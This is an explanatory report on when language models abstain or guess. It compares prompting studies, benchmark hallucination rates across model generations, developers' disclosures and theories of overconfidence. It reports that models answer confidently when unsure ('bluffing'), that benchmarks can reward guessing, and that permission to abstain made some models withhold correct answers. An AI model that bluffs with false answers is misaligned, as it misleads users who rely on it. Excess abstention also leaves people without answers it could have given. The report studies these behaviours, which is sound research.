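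Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions without any instruction. When it was instructed in the rubric to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 27% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 55% of those it had answered. It therefore tended to abstain on questions it was less likely to get right, although it also withheld some correct answers.

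*Honesty over Accuracy*, the source of the puzzle models described earlier, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about prompting. The researchers tested 11 leading models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions) and GPQA (multiple-choice questions in advanced science). They told the models that a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points.

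The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. On GSM8K, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 hardly changed how often they abstained. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −9.1 points per question. The researchers concluded that a prompt can't override training that rewards any answer over none.

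Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *I-CALM* that prompts can have a large effect. They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, with three prompts. The first contained only the question. The second added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The third, called I-CALM, included a request for the model's confidence, principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and a scoring rule of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. The scores appeared only in the prompt and were not used to train the model.

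| Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average score under the announced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45% | 52% | 3% | −0.05 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 23% | 6% | 71% | 0.45 |
| I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% | 0.34 |
| (Always abstaining) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Each time the model abstained, Zong and colleagues made it give its best guess. With I-CALM, about 20% of these guesses were right, compared with 65% of the answers the model had chosen to give. When the model was simply told it could abstain, it withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

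Under the rule announced in I-CALM, the model did better when it was simply permitted to abstain, although Zong and colleagues think this permission made it too cautious. That rule makes answering worthwhile only above 70% confidence, so a model whose answers are right 65% of the time would earn more by always abstaining. GPT-5 mini became much more cautious but still answered too often for the stated stakes, as did the four models on SimpleQA under the higher penalties.

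Selecting answers by the model's stated confidence worked slightly better than relying on the model's own decisions about when to answer. When Zong and colleagues kept the same number of answers but chose those with the highest confidence, 68% were right. The stated confidence was more accurate with I-CALM, with an expected calibration error of 0.10 across all questions, compared with 0.17 when the model only had to state its confidence.

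### Why the prompting tests disagree

The wording is one possible reason. *Honesty over Accuracy* raised the penalty for errors but always scored abstentions as 0, while the other two studies offered credit for abstaining. Zong and colleagues found that this credit had a stronger effect than any other part of their prompt. A model may respond differently to a bonus and a penalty even when they create the same incentives. But Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a brief test that stated penalties instead. GPT-5 mini also abstained on 71% of PopQA questions when it was merely allowed to, so credit isn't necessary for frequent abstention.

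The subject probably matters more. A model asked about an obscure person may be able to detect that it has no relevant memory. In a mathematics problem, it works through a series of steps and may not detect a mistake in one of them. A multiple-choice question also makes it easier to pick a plausible answer. Most of the models do well on GSM8K, so abstaining had little benefit when the penalty was 1. But with a penalty of 100, they should have abstained far more often than they did.

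The models differed too. *Honesty over Accuracy* included Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, while Kalai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro and other models from the second half of 2025. Behavior can change a lot from one generation to the next, as the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA show. Models also vary widely under the same instruction. Zong and colleagues found that, when simply told they could abstain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite declined 30% of PopQA questions and Llama-3-8B declined nearly all of them.

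Prompts can change how often some models guess about facts, but there is much less evidence that they do so on reasoning problems. Testing the same models with the same prompts on both would help separate the effects of prompt wording, question type and model.

### Newer models on a test that penalizes errors

AA-Omniscience, the test by Jackson and colleagues described earlier, comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test's overall score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, and its hallucination rate estimates how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer.

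When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* still gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 54 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 46. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published scores, accuracies and hallucination rates, which for GPT-5 are based on the original questions.

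| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is nearly as high as GPT-5's, but Claude gave less than half as many wrong answers because it answered many more questions correctly. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 9 more right than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong. Gemini leads when a wrong answer loses a full point, and Claude would lead if the penalty were less than about half a point. The choice between the small models trained with different penalties also depended on how heavily errors counted.

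OpenAI's models became both more accurate and more willing to abstain between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose by 4 points. In November the rate was up again, at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Removing easy questions shouldn't explain this increase, because the rate already leaves out questions that a model gets right. GPT-6.2 Astra was second in accuracy only to Claude Fable 5.2.

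Google's models changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 56% on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, about the same as Gemini 4 Carbon's on the harder questions, but hallucinated frequently, the technology news site The Decoder reported. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, and Gemini 4 Argon's is 4%.

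Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction. In November 2025, the company led the overall ranking because its model hallucinated less than its rivals. The Decoder later reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 but answered more often when unsure, and its hallucination rate rose from 36% to 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5 led the ranking in June 2026 because of its accuracy, not a low hallucination rate. Its result partly reflects Claude Opus 4.8, which took over on 9% of the questions.

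The leading models have become more accurate, but they haven't all become more willing to abstain. Larger models also tend to be more accurate, but The Decoder reports that they don't reliably have lower hallucination rates. On one version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, which is possible because a model can decline questions without knowing much.

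### What developers disclose

Developers' own figures are hard to compare with these. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Using archived copies of the page, Fortune (2026) found that within hours OpenAI had changed this figure to 2% and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of the models' performance.

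Artificial Analysis reported rates of 51% and 92% for the same two models, so the two companies must be measuring different things. A test with many easy questions, or one that counts errors as a share of all responses, would give much lower figures. Both sets of results still show a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

Other developers' disclosures vary. When Google released the Gemini 3.5 models, Mashable reported that the company had published a study of its latest models' factual accuracy but not their hallucination rates. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, covers both invented facts and resistance to false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card, describes honesty and fewer hallucinations as core training objectives and says the model did better than earlier Claude models on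 nearly every honesty measure. We can't tell from that description how the reward scores an abstention or a wrong answer.

OpenAI comes closer to describing a three-valued reward in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, it ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. But they call this ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Penalties of 0.01 and 100 would both fit the ranking but lead to almost opposite behavior. The Model Spec also describes intended behavior, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI uses a matching reward in training.

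### Other explanations for overconfidence

Pretraining gives models a tendency to produce falsehoods before any reward applies. Kalai and colleagues prove this by connecting writing to a simpler task, deciding whether a given response is valid. Suppose a test of this task draws half its items from valid responses and half at random from E plausible errors. Each error then makes up 1 ÷ 2E of the test. A pretrained model can take the test by accepting any response to which it gives a probability above 1 ÷ E. If it accepts an error, it must therefore write that error more than twice as often as the test contains it. With V valid responses, this leads to

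error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V ÷ E − δ

where δ measures the model's miscalibration at the cut-off of 1 ÷ E. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and at most two valid responses, the right date and an abstention. If a well-calibrated model misjudges 10% of the test items, it must give a wrong birthday at least 19% of the time.

Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard to judge. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The share of facts seen once matters because it estimates how much the model has never seen. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong because the training data mention them many times.

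The proof explains less about models after later training. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the formula allows for this because the model's δ is large. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained models are fairly well calibrated in the probabilities they give to words. Pretraining can therefore explain why a model has a plausible false answer available, but not why it gives that answer instead of abstaining.

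Human raters may also encourage confidence. Many models learn from people's judgments of which response is better, and *Honesty over Accuracy* argues that this training treats an abstention as a failure to be helpful. Someone who can't check two answers might well prefer the one that sounds more certain. That preference could affect how models respond to requests that have no checkable answer, where a correctness reward doesn't apply. However, Kalai and colleagues list human feedback among the methods that have reduced hallucinations. Guessing can also develop without raters. In the earlier abstention experiments, training on correctness alone nearly eliminated "I don't know".

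Another possible cause, discussed earlier, is that developers choose models partly by benchmarks that reward guessing. The SimpleQA experiment shows how this could happen. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. When the question didn't mention scoring, this had the following effect:

| Model | Wrong answers, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
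|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 71% → 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 49% → 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 49% → 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 37% → 34% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this method for all four models. With a stated rubric, the method improved the score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the researchers changed the method so that when the model's two answers disagreed, it chose the better one instead of abstaining. The experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage a useful safeguard, but not how often developers have rejected one for this reason.

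Recent changes in benchmarks offer a rough test of the theory that benchmarks influence which models ship. Artificial Analysis made AA-Omniscience part of its headline Intelligence Index in 2026, giving developers a more visible reason to reduce errors. Hallucination rates for Google's and OpenAI's models later fell sharply, which fits the theory. But a developer can also raise its AA-Omniscience score by teaching a model more facts, and Claude Opus 5 scored higher than its predecessor while bluffing more often.
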